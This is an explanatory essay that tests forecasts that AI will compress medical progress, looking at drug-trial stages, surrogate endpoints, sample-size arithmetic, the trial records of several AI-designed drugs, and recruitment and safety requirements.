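# Surrogate endpoints and the forecast that AI will compress medical progress

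## The forecast, and what a drug trial has to show

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in a drug trial in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, a company testing a pill meant to prevent strokes can measure blood pressure within weeks, while counting strokes would take years. Regulators accept many surrogates, some with good evidence behind them and some with little, but for several serious diseases they have none they fully trust. How long it takes to learn that a new treatment works depends a good deal on whether its disease has a well-supported surrogate.

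Several heads of AI companies forecast that AI will end most major diseases within about a decade. The fullest statement of this forecast is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, a former biologist, runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human scientists would otherwise make in 50 to 100.

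### The 2024 forecast

The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, by which Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and ordering materials, and it works alone on tasks that last hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or much later, and he set the question of timing aside.

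Amodei argues that biology advances mainly through rare discoveries that give scientists a new way to measure or alter living things. He says about one arrives each year, and together they drive more than half of all progress. Examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. He thinks more intelligence would bring more of these discoveries, for three reasons. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come sooner; biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes at will. Most do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them side by side. He guesses that powerful AI would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, and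 ten times the usual pace for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years' worth of progress.

That multiplication covers only discoveries. To extend the forecast to medicine, Amodei needs a further premise, which he states in passing, that "everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them". The forecast for patients therefore depends on how much of medicine does not follow from discoveries.

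He concedes that many things will slow progress. Cells and animals grow only so fast, and experiments on people often take years, or decades when the outcome is a distant one. Clean data are scarce, and the body's chemistry is so entangled that isolating one effect is hard for anyone. Legal requirements on trials add more time, some of it needless in his view. Since many experiments must build on the results of earlier ones, he is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into a single year. He says fairly little about trials themselves, but he expects drugs with large effects to get through them in about a year, and he hopes that better laboratory models will reduce the number of attempts. His forecast depends heavily on that one-year figure. If proof takes eight years instead, a drug that AI invents in the third year of a ten-year window will reach nobody before the window closes.

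Amodei also lists what he would expect: prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, cures for most genetic and mental illness, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says he has no rigorous method for the list, but the cancer forecast can be roughly checked. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for some decades, which he says already puts humanity on course to eliminate most cancer this century, and he thinks cuts of 95% or more in deaths and new cases are possible. If the death rate kept falling by 2% a year, 36% of the original rate would remain after 50 years and 13% after 100. A 95% cut would take about 148 years, so achieving it would require compressing more than a century of progress at the current pace.

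### The forecasts in their latest wording

Amodei has since given the forecast a deadline. On 10 November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the company released a video for investors. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him saying in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade". Two months earlier, he had given a range of 5 to 10 years for most diseases, as *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported. The timing has hardly changed since his 2024 essay, which said that an early arrival of powerful AI would put the results 7 to 12 years away, between 2031 and 2036, but the claim is now stronger. The essay listed heart disease under "improved treatment", and he expected some rare, stubborn cancers to persist. Anthropic's founders were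 more cautious in their letter to investors, which describes AI as "potentially curing" such diseases and gives no deadline.

Demis Hassabis has moved the other way, from a tentative timeline to none. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and heads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind. Asked in April 2025 whether AI could end all disease, he answered "Maybe within the next decade or so", according to Business Today (2025). In May 2026 he spoke of "one day solving all disease" at Google's developer conference, as quoted in Song's *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?*. In an August 2026 message to staff, published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he hoped that AI would "help finally cure diseases like cancer", again without a date.

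Hassabis remains bold about the speed of drug development. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his suggestion that AI could cut a process of about ten years to months or even weeks, along with his caution that a protein's shape is only one part of making a medicine. The progress of his own company, Isomorphic Labs, gives some idea of how far off that is. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and described its results as preclinical, meaning they came before any testing in people.

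Doctors and drug makers have objected, though not all to the same claim. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year timeline for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness impossible. According to Ramesh, Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was rejecting a different forecast, that AI could cure 90% of diseases in seven years. Leiden told the Wall Street Journal that his company had evaluated about 50 AI firms against a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. His test is a fair warning about the tools on sale, but it has less force against Amodei, who assumes a far more capable system and could accept that all those firms failed. An objection that would still hold if AI improved has to concern the part of the work that intelligence does not speed up much. The obvious candidate is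 the time it takes to learn what a drug does to people.

### Discoveries, treatments and longer lives

In these forecasts, "progress" shifts between three meanings. Amodei's tenfold estimate refers to discoveries, and AI is already contributing some. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's share prospectus on a "molecular machine" that Claude discovered and that might one day serve as a tool, "perhaps for gene editing". Treatments are further off. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2026 that most of its own drug research is still preclinical. In August, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's statement that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not delivered.

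The promise of doubled lifespans is about longer healthy lives, which depend on medicine but also on smoking, diet, income, and whether people can get and afford existing drugs. Amodei notes that the near-doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood.

New treatments are the best measure for testing the forecast, and the one used from here on. A discovery doesn't help patients until it leads to a treatment, and people don't agree on how to count discoveries. Life expectancy responds late and to too many causes. A treatment has an approval date and a public record of trials. However, regulators sometimes approve a drug before anyone has shown that it helps patients, so the count must include only treatments proven to help, with early approvals listed separately until there is proof.

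Latency is the time one treatment takes from idea to proof, and throughput is the number of treatments proved per year. AI could raise throughput a great deal by supplying more good candidates to test in parallel, even if latency stayed the same. But a forecast with a deadline, unlike an open-ended one, also depends on latency. If trials take twelve years, starting ten times as many now would add no proven treatments within ten years.

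### How a drug trial works

A candidate drug first goes through tests on cells and animals. Testing in people then runs through three phases:

- In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and what dose is safe.
- Phase 2 enrols patients, typically one hundred to several hundred, and looks for a first sign that the drug acts on the disease.
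- Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Regulators base most approvals on these results.

The comparison in phase 3 depends on randomisation, meaning that chance decides who gets the drug. If doctors chose, they might favour fitter patients or desperate ones, and the results would reflect that choice. Many patients also get better or worse whatever they take. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what, so that their hopes don't bias what they report.

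Since 1962, US law has required a company to show, through adequate and well-controlled studies, that its drug has the effects claimed on its label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, has traditionally looked for two such studies, though it can accept one with supporting evidence.

The requirements are strict because most candidate drugs fail. Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 is eventually approved. Published estimates range from roughly 8% to 14%, depending on the years covered and how the analysts count, and the most candidates fail in phase 2. Some fail because of side effects or because the company changes its plans. Many don't help patients, even though each had the plausible mechanism and encouraging animal results needed to get a trial funded. AI may well improve those odds, but until it has done so by a wide margin, a good argument that a drug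 should work remains a poor substitute for observing what happens to patients who take it.

### Endpoints, and the ones that stand in for them

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives, such as a stroke, the ability to walk, or death. A biomarker is a measurable biological sign, such as a blood level or a scan result, which the patient may never notice. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker or other early outcome that a trial uses in place of a clinical endpoint.

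Using a surrogate endpoint can make a trial much shorter, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 people with high blood pressure join a trial, half on a new drug and half on a placebo. Each year 1 in 100 untreated people has a stroke, and the drug prevents a fifth of strokes. After one year the researchers would expect 50 strokes in the placebo group and 40 in the drug group, a gap that chance could easily produce. After four years they would expect about 200 and 160, a difference that just passes the usual statistical test. A 10-point fall in average blood pressure, by contrast, would show up clearly in a couple of hundred people within two or three months, because every participant supplies a blood pressure measurement but only a few have strokes.

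The saving is real only if lower blood pressure means fewer strokes, for this drug as well as for earlier ones. That kind of link is better established for some surrogates than for others. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, traces the distinction between "validated" and "reasonably likely" surrogates to Robert Temple, an FDA official in the 1980s. A validated surrogate is one that regulators already accept as a reliable measure of benefit, in principle because trials have shown that treatments which move the marker also improve the outcome. The institute gives blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke as an example. A validated surrogate can support full approval. A reasonably likely surrogate has weaker support, perhaps a convincing biological mechanism plus some clinical data. It can support only accelerated approval, a route the FDA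 created in 1992 during the HIV epidemic, and the company must still run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

This difference matters a lot for the forecast. A validated surrogate shortens latency because trials don't have to count strokes again for each new pill. A reasonably likely surrogate lets a drug go on sale sooner, but proof that it helps patients still arrives at about the same time.

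Slow endpoints also influence which drugs companies try to develop. A company usually files its patents near the moment of discovery, so each year in trials leaves one less year of protected sales. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 comparison in which quick surrogates were the basis for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours. The blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. Other differences could account for part of that gap, but the researchers also estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Slow endpoints can therefore reduce the number of candidate drugs before any trial begins, and cheap discovery by AI would remove only part of that deterrent.

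How long a trial needs to show that a drug works depends on the disease. A trial of an antibiotic can see within days or weeks whether patients recover, so it needs no surrogate. A trial of a new blood pressure pill can use a validated one. Trials in early Alzheimer's disease commonly follow memory and daily function for about a year and a half, and a trial of a drug meant to prevent the disease in healthy people would need much longer. For aging, Amodei himself guesses that reliable biomarkers may be the most important thing missing. AI that finds drugs faster would help at the start of development in all of these cases, but in some of them the extra candidates would then have to wait to be tested. For which diseases would the wait for a trustworthy endpoint set the pace once discovery is fast?

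## Finding the slow stages: what AI has shortened so far

A new drug usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive the disease. Chemists look for compounds that bind to it, then adjust the best ones until they last long enough in the blood and don't affect other proteins. The resulting compound goes through safety tests in animals, three phases of trials in people, and a regulator's review. AI could in principle help at every stage, but so far its measured time savings have come mostly before the first human trial.

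### How long each stage takes

The figures below come from two industry analyses. Average times and pass rates for trials and review come from the trade group BIO and the data firms Informa and QLS, which tracked thousands of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The figures for earlier stages, and all the costs, come from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The costs are in 2008 dollars and too low for today, but they still show roughly how spending divides between stages.

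| Stage | Average time | Share that pass | Cost per project entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | 4.5 years | 51% | $9 million |
| Animal and safety tests | 1 year | 69% | $5 million |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | $15 million |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | $40 million |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | $150 million |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | $40 million |

On these averages, a successful drug takes about 16 years, 10.5 of them after the first human trial begins. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites up to 15 years and $2.6 billion per drug, while the investment bank William Blair uses ten years and more than $2 billion in *How AI Is and Isn't Rewriting the Life of a Drug*. These dollar figures spread the cost of failed drugs over the few that succeed, and often include the cost of tying up money for so long.

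The FDA's public guide gives shorter times, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reproduces: several months for phase 1, up to two years for phase 2 and one to four years for phase 3. Those figures are for a single study, whereas the BIO averages run from the start of one stage to the start of the next, so they include planning, raising money and any extra trials. Companies therefore spend a good part of the 10.5 years on activities other than watching patients, and FDA reforms might save some of that time.

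### What AI has made faster

The clearest timings come from Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company. It says it produced 22 drug candidates between 2021 and 2024, taking 13 months on average to reach a molecule ready for formal safety testing. It puts the usual time at two and a half to four years. The company chose both numbers, and nobody has run the same project with and without AI. If the numbers are about right, AI saves roughly one and a half to three years per drug, or a tenth to a fifth of the total development time.

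The gains there fit the argument in Shaywitz (2026), *AI in Drug R&D*, that AI does well where relevant data are plentiful, the goal is precise, and feedback is fast, cheap and reliable. Designing a molecule to bind a known protein often meets all of these conditions, because a laboratory can quickly check whether it binds, while showing that a drug slows dementia meets almost none of them. Shaywitz also reports that Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, divides the work into linking a disease to a mechanism, turning that mechanism into a drug, and getting the drug to the right patients. Much of AI's visible progress has been in the second task, and she warns that the resulting molecules may target the wrong mechanism.

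Molecules that bind to biological targets have always been fairly common. Public databases list more than a million compounds with known biological activity, compared with a few thousand marketed drugs. To become a medicine, a compound must also reach the right tissue at a safe dose and change the course of the disease.

Within trials, the help so far is mostly administrative. Shaywitz expects AI to improve the choice of patients and hospitals, the drafting of regulatory documents and the handling of data. But Bijan Salehizadeh, a health-care investor, told Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, that he feared AI would be limited to statistics and medical writing, while the big costs lie in opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. Neither gives a measured saving. Even if AI organised a trial perfectly, researchers would still have to wait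 for the disease to run its course.

### Why phase 2 failures matter most

In August 2026 a team led by the drug-discovery researcher Andreas Bender, and including Shaywitz, reviewed the field in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* and called evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". According to Primack and Rychlewski's summary of the review, AI had become good at identifying candidates, but those candidates had the same trouble in phase 2 as any others. The team also modelled equal improvements in speed, cost or success at different stages, and found that better success in trials, especially around phase 2, had the greatest effect. Much AI work, however, concentrates on finding molecules.

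By a rough calculation from the table, one approval takes about 36 discovery projects and nearly 7 drugs entering phase 2. If a fifth of phase 2 failures became successes, the pass rate would rise from 29% to 43%, and total spending per approved drug would fall by about 24%. The same cut in failures would save 12% in phase 3 and 8% in phase 1. Making discovery a fifth cheaper would save only 5%, and even free discovery would save 27%, barely more than the phase 2 improvement. Reducing phase 2 failures saves so much because phase 2 has the highest failure rate in the table, and each failure there also loses the money spent on that drug's earlier stages.

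The order depends partly on what counts as an equal improvement. If each pass rate rose by a fifth, instead of each failure rate falling by a fifth, phase 3 would come first, with a saving of 16% against 12% for phase 2. Either way, raising success rates in trials is worth more than making discovery cheaper. But higher success rates would mainly raise throughput, since a drug that was going to succeed anyway would still take just as long.

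The most-quoted figures on whether AI has improved the odds in phase 2 come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis, which counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, and 4 among 10 that had completed phase 2. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, interprets this as progress in chemistry. Better-designed molecules should be easier to tolerate, which helps in phase 1, but a well-made molecule aimed at the wrong target will still fail in phase 2.

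That reading is plausible, but ten drugs are far too few to show whether it is right. Four successes in ten are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI may have doubled the odds of success in phase 2 or left them unchanged. The phase 1 result is better supported, though it may partly reflect young companies' eagerness to move their drugs forward.

One reason for doubt is the quality of the evidence that AI learns from. Jack Scannell, who also co-wrote the review, points out in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* that nearly all the drugs that fail in people had presumably worked in mice and cell cultures. A system trained on mouse and cell data could become excellent at predicting what works in mice without getting better at predicting what works in people. To pick drugs that succeed more often in phase 2, it would need measurements that better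 reflect human disease, and collecting those takes more laboratory and clinical work.

### Three drugs, and how long their trials took

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, a disease that causes red, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it using physics-based simulation and machine learning, so people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug. The Japanese company Takeda now owns it.

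Trials of psoriasis drugs measure how much of the skin clears. Doctors score the area, redness, thickness and scaling of the patches, then count the patients whose score improves by at least 75%, at least 90% or 100%. RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* describes a phase 3 trial with 1,108 participants. By week 16, more than half of those on zasocitinib had improved by at least 90%, and about 30% had completely clear skin. A separate trial compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. At week 16, 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% of those on Sotyktu had completely clear skin, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

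Patients can see and feel the difference between inflamed and clear skin, so clear skin is a clinical endpoint and needs no surrogate. It takes only 16 weeks to measure, but Takeda began phase 3 in late 2023, announced the main results in December 2025, and expects the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027, more than three years after the phase began.

Recruitment, longer follow-up and review took up much of the difference. Doctors needed to know whether the improvement lasted. Dermatology Times reports that over 90% of patients who had responded by week 40 and stayed on the drug kept their response through week 60. The programme also had to check for harm in nearly 3,000 people. By week 16, Takeda had recorded serious adverse events in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on an older pill, apremilast, and under 1% on placebo. A trial with 50 patients in each group could easily miss a gap of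 that size.

Rentosertib is a better test of AI because Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico began the project in 2019 and had a candidate about 18 months later. Its phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, enrolled 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. The main endpoint was safety, and a secondary one was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 ml in the placebo group.

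The result is encouraging but uncertain. Those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the uncertainty ranges around their averages overlapped. Lung capacity is also a surrogate for what patients care about, which is breathing comfortably and staying alive. Regulators have approved earlier drugs for this disease because they slowed the loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks, so a much longer trial would need to confirm the 12-week gain. Even this small trial took about a year and a half from first patient to first results.

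The drug REC-994 shows how early scan results can mislead. Recursion, a company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, tested it as a treatment for clusters of malformed blood vessels in the brain. In a trial of 62 patients, the clusters appeared to be shrinking on scans after 12 months at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that it was one of three drugs the company shelved that month after a merger, a decision a spokesperson called "data-driven". Bilodeau also cites Verge Genomics, which used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. That drug never got beyond an early trial.

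### Would stronger AI have done better?

Optimists answer that these drugs are products of much weaker AI. The venture capital firm a16z argued in 2024 that approvals are a lagging indicator, because trials take so long, and that AI in biology was still in its "GPT-2 era", after the crude language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The argument is reasonable, since Insilico was already working on rentosertib in 2019. Isomorphic Labs has far newer systems. *The Oncology Advantage* (Giani, 2026) notes that the company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 to move its programmes towards human trials. Its results were still preclinical in November.

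So the trial record is weak evidence about how drugs designed with today's best systems will fare. It doesn't show that they will fail in phase 2 at the usual rate, and it gives no reason to expect a large improvement. If AI raised the phase 2 pass rate from 30% to 45%, researchers would need results from about 80 drugs to detect the change reliably. They would need about 20 to detect a doubling to 60%. A project that started today would finish phase 2 in late 2034, even if it matched Insilico's pace in discovery and the table's averages afterwards.

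The cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years since the 1950s, a trend cited by William Blair and known as Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backwards). It continued through genetic engineering, genome sequencing and robotic screening of compounds. AI may not follow the same pattern, because those tools mostly supplied more data or more molecules, while a system as capable as the one Amodei describes might work out which diseases a molecule would treat. But earlier laboratory results were also impressive, and they did not make drug development more productive overall.

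The record is more informative about time. Zasocitinib's phase 3 trials took as long as they did because Takeda had to recruit patients and follow them for more than a year. A better-designed molecule would have needed much the same schedule, unless its effects were strong enough to justify a different kind of trial. The optimists' reply is therefore much more convincing about success rates than about the length of trials.

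### More candidates for the same trials

If AI makes drug candidates cheaper to produce before it makes them more likely to work, trials could become crowded. Bruce Booth, who invests in early-stage biotech companies and describes himself as a believer in AI, predicted this in October 2026. AI models work best on proteins scientists already understand, so in his view small companies will use them to produce more drugs against the same popular targets. Pearlman reports that Booth counted more than 100 programmes worldwide on each of the top eight targets and expects the problem to worsen for three to five years before it improves. Booth also expects shortages of safety-testing and manufacturing capacity, and competition for trial patients.

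This is an investor's prediction, and his main worry is the return on investment. Figures on the existing pipeline support part of it. Shaywitz cites Koller's finding that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs under development in 2024 involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The total pipeline had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering it each year had fallen sharply. Approvals did not double with the pipeline. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the FDA approved 50 novel drugs in 2024, in line with recent years. Formation Bio concludes that trials are the bottleneck. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a slowdown in discovery would not easily explain a pipeline that nearly doubled. Some of the newer candidates may not have had time to reach approval.

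Booth accepts that crowding may give patients better drugs. Zasocitinib is a good example, since it came after Sotyktu, acts on the same target and cleared more skin. But a second, better psoriasis pill is still a smaller advance than the first effective treatment for a disease.

The larger risk for a forecast with a deadline is that competition for patients slows individual trials. Suppose a disease has 3,000 patients a year who are eligible and willing to join a trial, and each phase 3 trial needs 1,000 of them. That is enough for three trials a year. If nine companies start trials at once, they need three years' worth of patients, so some or all of the trials will take longer to recruit. Extra money can open more hospitals to research, but it can't increase the number of people with the disease. Recruitment would be faster if each trial needed fewer patients.

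## Would a much stronger drug need a shorter trial?

A trial needs fewer patients to detect a large effect, and Amodei uses this to justify his one-year figure. He argues that trials are slow mostly because researchers have to test drugs that "barely work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, and he thinks Alzheimer's drugs are similar. Detecting such a small benefit takes a huge study, and regulators must then weigh the benefit against the harms. He also blames bureaucracy for some of the delay.

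His counterexample is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. He therefore allows about one year to take a drug from start to finish. The average successful drug now spends ten and a half years in trials and review. At one year per attempt, researchers could fail a few times on the same disease and still succeed within a decade.

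### Confidence is different from strength

The one-year figure came up again in early 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei answered that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast", and Patel then asked him to suppose that they took a year. Amodei also said that the approval process developed around weak drugs with serious side effects, and that it would get backed up once AI began supplying many better ones.

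Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics PhD who campaigns for faster trials, objected in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better drugs would fail less often, but confidence in a drug wouldn't speed up patient recruitment, follow-up or the course of the disease. Teslo attributes the year to Amodei, although in the interview it was Patel who supposed it. Her criticism applies equally to the essay, where the figure is Amodei's own.

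Teslo is right about confidence, but Amodei's argument depends on the size of the drug's effect. A drug that is almost certain to work will still need a long trial if its effect is small, while the benefit of a drug that prevents most deaths will be clear quickly, even if nobody expected it to succeed. In a footnote, Teslo says that researchers can check a trial's results at planned points and stop early if the benefit is overwhelming, and that the FDA has faster routes for such drugs, but she doesn't consider this a general solution.

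Like Jack Scannell, she doubts that AI can design such drugs without more data from people, and the small early trials that supply those data take time. She suggests copying Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator is only notified. Industry leaders told her informally that sites there start treating patients about twice as fast as in the United States. One reader of her essay replied on Asimov Press that she had the wrong kind of AI in mind. The reader argued that a system smarter than the best researchers would need no more data than they do, and might invent faster ways of getting it, such as testing drugs on organs grown in a laboratory. Nobody can settle this yet. If the reader is right and AI does produce much stronger drugs, how much shorter would their trials be?

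### Counting strokes and deaths

Many large trials compare how often something bad happens, such as a stroke or a death, in the treated group and the control group. The hazard ratio is the rate in treated patients divided by the rate in controls, so a drug that prevents a fifth of strokes has a hazard ratio of 0.8. What matters for the statistics is the number of events, because patients who stay well add little information. When the two groups are the same size, the number of events needed is approximately:

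D = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

- D is the total number of events in both groups together.
- HR is the hazard ratio the researchers want to be able to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the drug has no effect, HR is 1 and ln HR is 0, so no number of events would be enough.
- z₁ sets how strict the test is. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, when the drug does nothing. That makes z₁ 1.96.
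- z₂ sets the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting the effect if the effect is real. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.
- The 4 comes from the equal split. In the general version, given in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, the 4 is replaced by 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of patients in one group.

With the usual settings, the numerator is about 31.4. For a hazard ratio of 0.8, (ln HR)² is about 0.050, so the trial needs 631 events; *An approach to trial design and analysis* gives 632. For a hazard ratio of 0.5, (ln HR)² is about 0.480, so the trial needs 65 events.

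The table applies this to the stroke trial from the first section, which has 10,000 people, half of them on the drug. Without the drug, the risk of stroke is 1% a year. Everyone is assumed to join on the same day and stay in the trial.

| Hazard ratio | Strokes prevented | Events needed | Time to reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 2,828 | 30 years or more |
| 0.8 | 20% | 631 | 7 years |
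| 0.7 | 30% | 247 | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 50% | 65 | 10 months |
| 0.2 | 80% | 12 | 2 to 3 months |

At a hazard ratio of 0.8, the control group has 50 strokes a year and the treated group has 40, so it takes seven years to reach the 631 strokes the trial needs. If the same trial ran for four years, its odds of success would be only slightly better than even. At a hazard ratio of 0.5, the two groups have a total of 75 strokes a year and the trial needs only 65, so it takes less than a year. The last row is rough because the formula becomes unreliable with so few strokes.

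Amodei is right that weak drugs are a major cause of long trials. A trial of a drug that prevents half of strokes would finish more than six years sooner than a trial of one that prevents a fifth. Even a near-perfect drug would shorten the trial by only about another eight months.

The formula gives the number of events a trial needs, which a company can reach by waiting longer or by enrolling more people. To detect a 20% reduction within one year, the stroke trial would need about 70,000 participants. A trial can enroll fewer people if they are sicker, because more of them will have events. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the example of a heart failure trial that needs 1,156 deaths or hospital admissions to detect a reduction of about 15%. Since 54% of the patients would die or be admitted during the trial, about 2,100 patients are enough.

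The COVID vaccines had unusual advantages. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people during a surge of infections, and people who caught the virus usually fell ill within days. The main analysis included 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Few diseases make so many people ill so quickly. Governments had promised to buy the doses, so companies could overlap trial phases and start manufacturing before they had results. The US also authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, before granting full approval the following August. Amodei told Patel that getting the vaccine to everyone took a year and a half.

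### What a large effect leaves unproved

The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), an essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, that regulators tie every major requirement to the uncertainty it is meant to resolve. They would drop patient trials for some near-copies of existing biological drugs, because laboratory comparisons already resolve the uncertainty, but would insist on one for an Alzheimer's drug with an untried mechanism, regardless of the AI's confidence in it. By their test, a large early effect resolves whether the drug works at all but leaves several other uncertainties.

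Some benefits start late. Suppose a drug does nothing for two years, perhaps because it stops new damage while the old damage runs its course, and then halves the risk of stroke. After ten months, the 10,000-person trial would find no difference. With the usual test, the trial would need about four years, because the strokes from the first two years dilute the later difference. *An approach to trial design and analysis* describes a test better suited to effects that change over time, but that test needs about 20% more events than the usual one if the effect turns out to be steady.

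A benefit can also fade, and a ten-month trial can't show whether it lasts for the decades that many patients with chronic disease take their drugs. Cancers become resistant, and immune systems start attacking some biological drugs. Researchers could stop comparing the groups early and keep following the treated patients, but once the control group switches to the new drug, researchers lose the best way to tell whether its advantage lasts.

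Testing a drug that prevents disease in healthy people is harder still, because few of them would fall ill anyway. If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, a trial of 10,000 people would need nearly nine years to show that a drug halves it. Safety also matters more, because the drug would spare only 1 person in 2,000 each year, and an equally rare serious side effect could cancel that benefit.

Regulators also expect companies to treat a minimum number of people for a minimum time. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the US text of a guideline agreed with Europe and Japan, covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. About 1,500 people should receive the drug in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. A company can usually apply with the six-month data, but it has to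 supply the one-year data before US approval. The European regulator's page, *ICH E1 Population exposure*, lists the guideline as current.

For these drugs, a year of treatment alone takes up all of Amodei's year, leaving no time to find a dose, recruit patients and review the results. The guideline doesn't apply to short courses of treatment or to deadly diseases, and it allows other exceptions, such as for rare diseases.

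Even this minimum leaves much unknown. According to the guideline, if 100 people take a drug for a year without a serious reaction, the true yearly risk is probably no higher than 3%. By the same calculation, ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people. Companies aren't expected to characterise harms rarer than that before approval. The guideline suggests treating more people when there is reason to fear late harms, when healthy people will take the drug to prevent disease, or when the evidence of benefit comes from a surrogate endpoint. So a company that uses a surrogate to show benefit sooner may need to treat more people to assess safety.

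The psoriasis pill zasocitinib shows how much of a trial programme can go to questions other than efficacy. By the standard sample-size calculation, about 60 patients in each group would have been enough to show that it clears skin more often than the older pill, but Takeda checked for harm in nearly 3,000 patients.

How much of this caution is worthwhile depends partly on values. In late 2020 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My vaccine crackpottery*, accepted that a vaccine for billions of healthy people needs a high standard of safety, and asked only that people harmed by a faulty vaccine count the same as people harmed by COVID. That is a strong argument for speed during a pandemic, when many people die during each month of delay, but a much weaker one for a new pill when patients already have several that work.

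Recruitment also limits how short a trial can be. The ten-month figure in the table assumed that all 10,000 people joined on the first day. If they joined steadily over two years, the 65th stroke would come after about 22 months, before recruitment had finished. The strong drug's trial would still end years before the weak drug's, but the speed of recruitment would now determine its length. Teslo expects AI to help with recruitment, though she doubts it would shorten trials much without regulatory reform.

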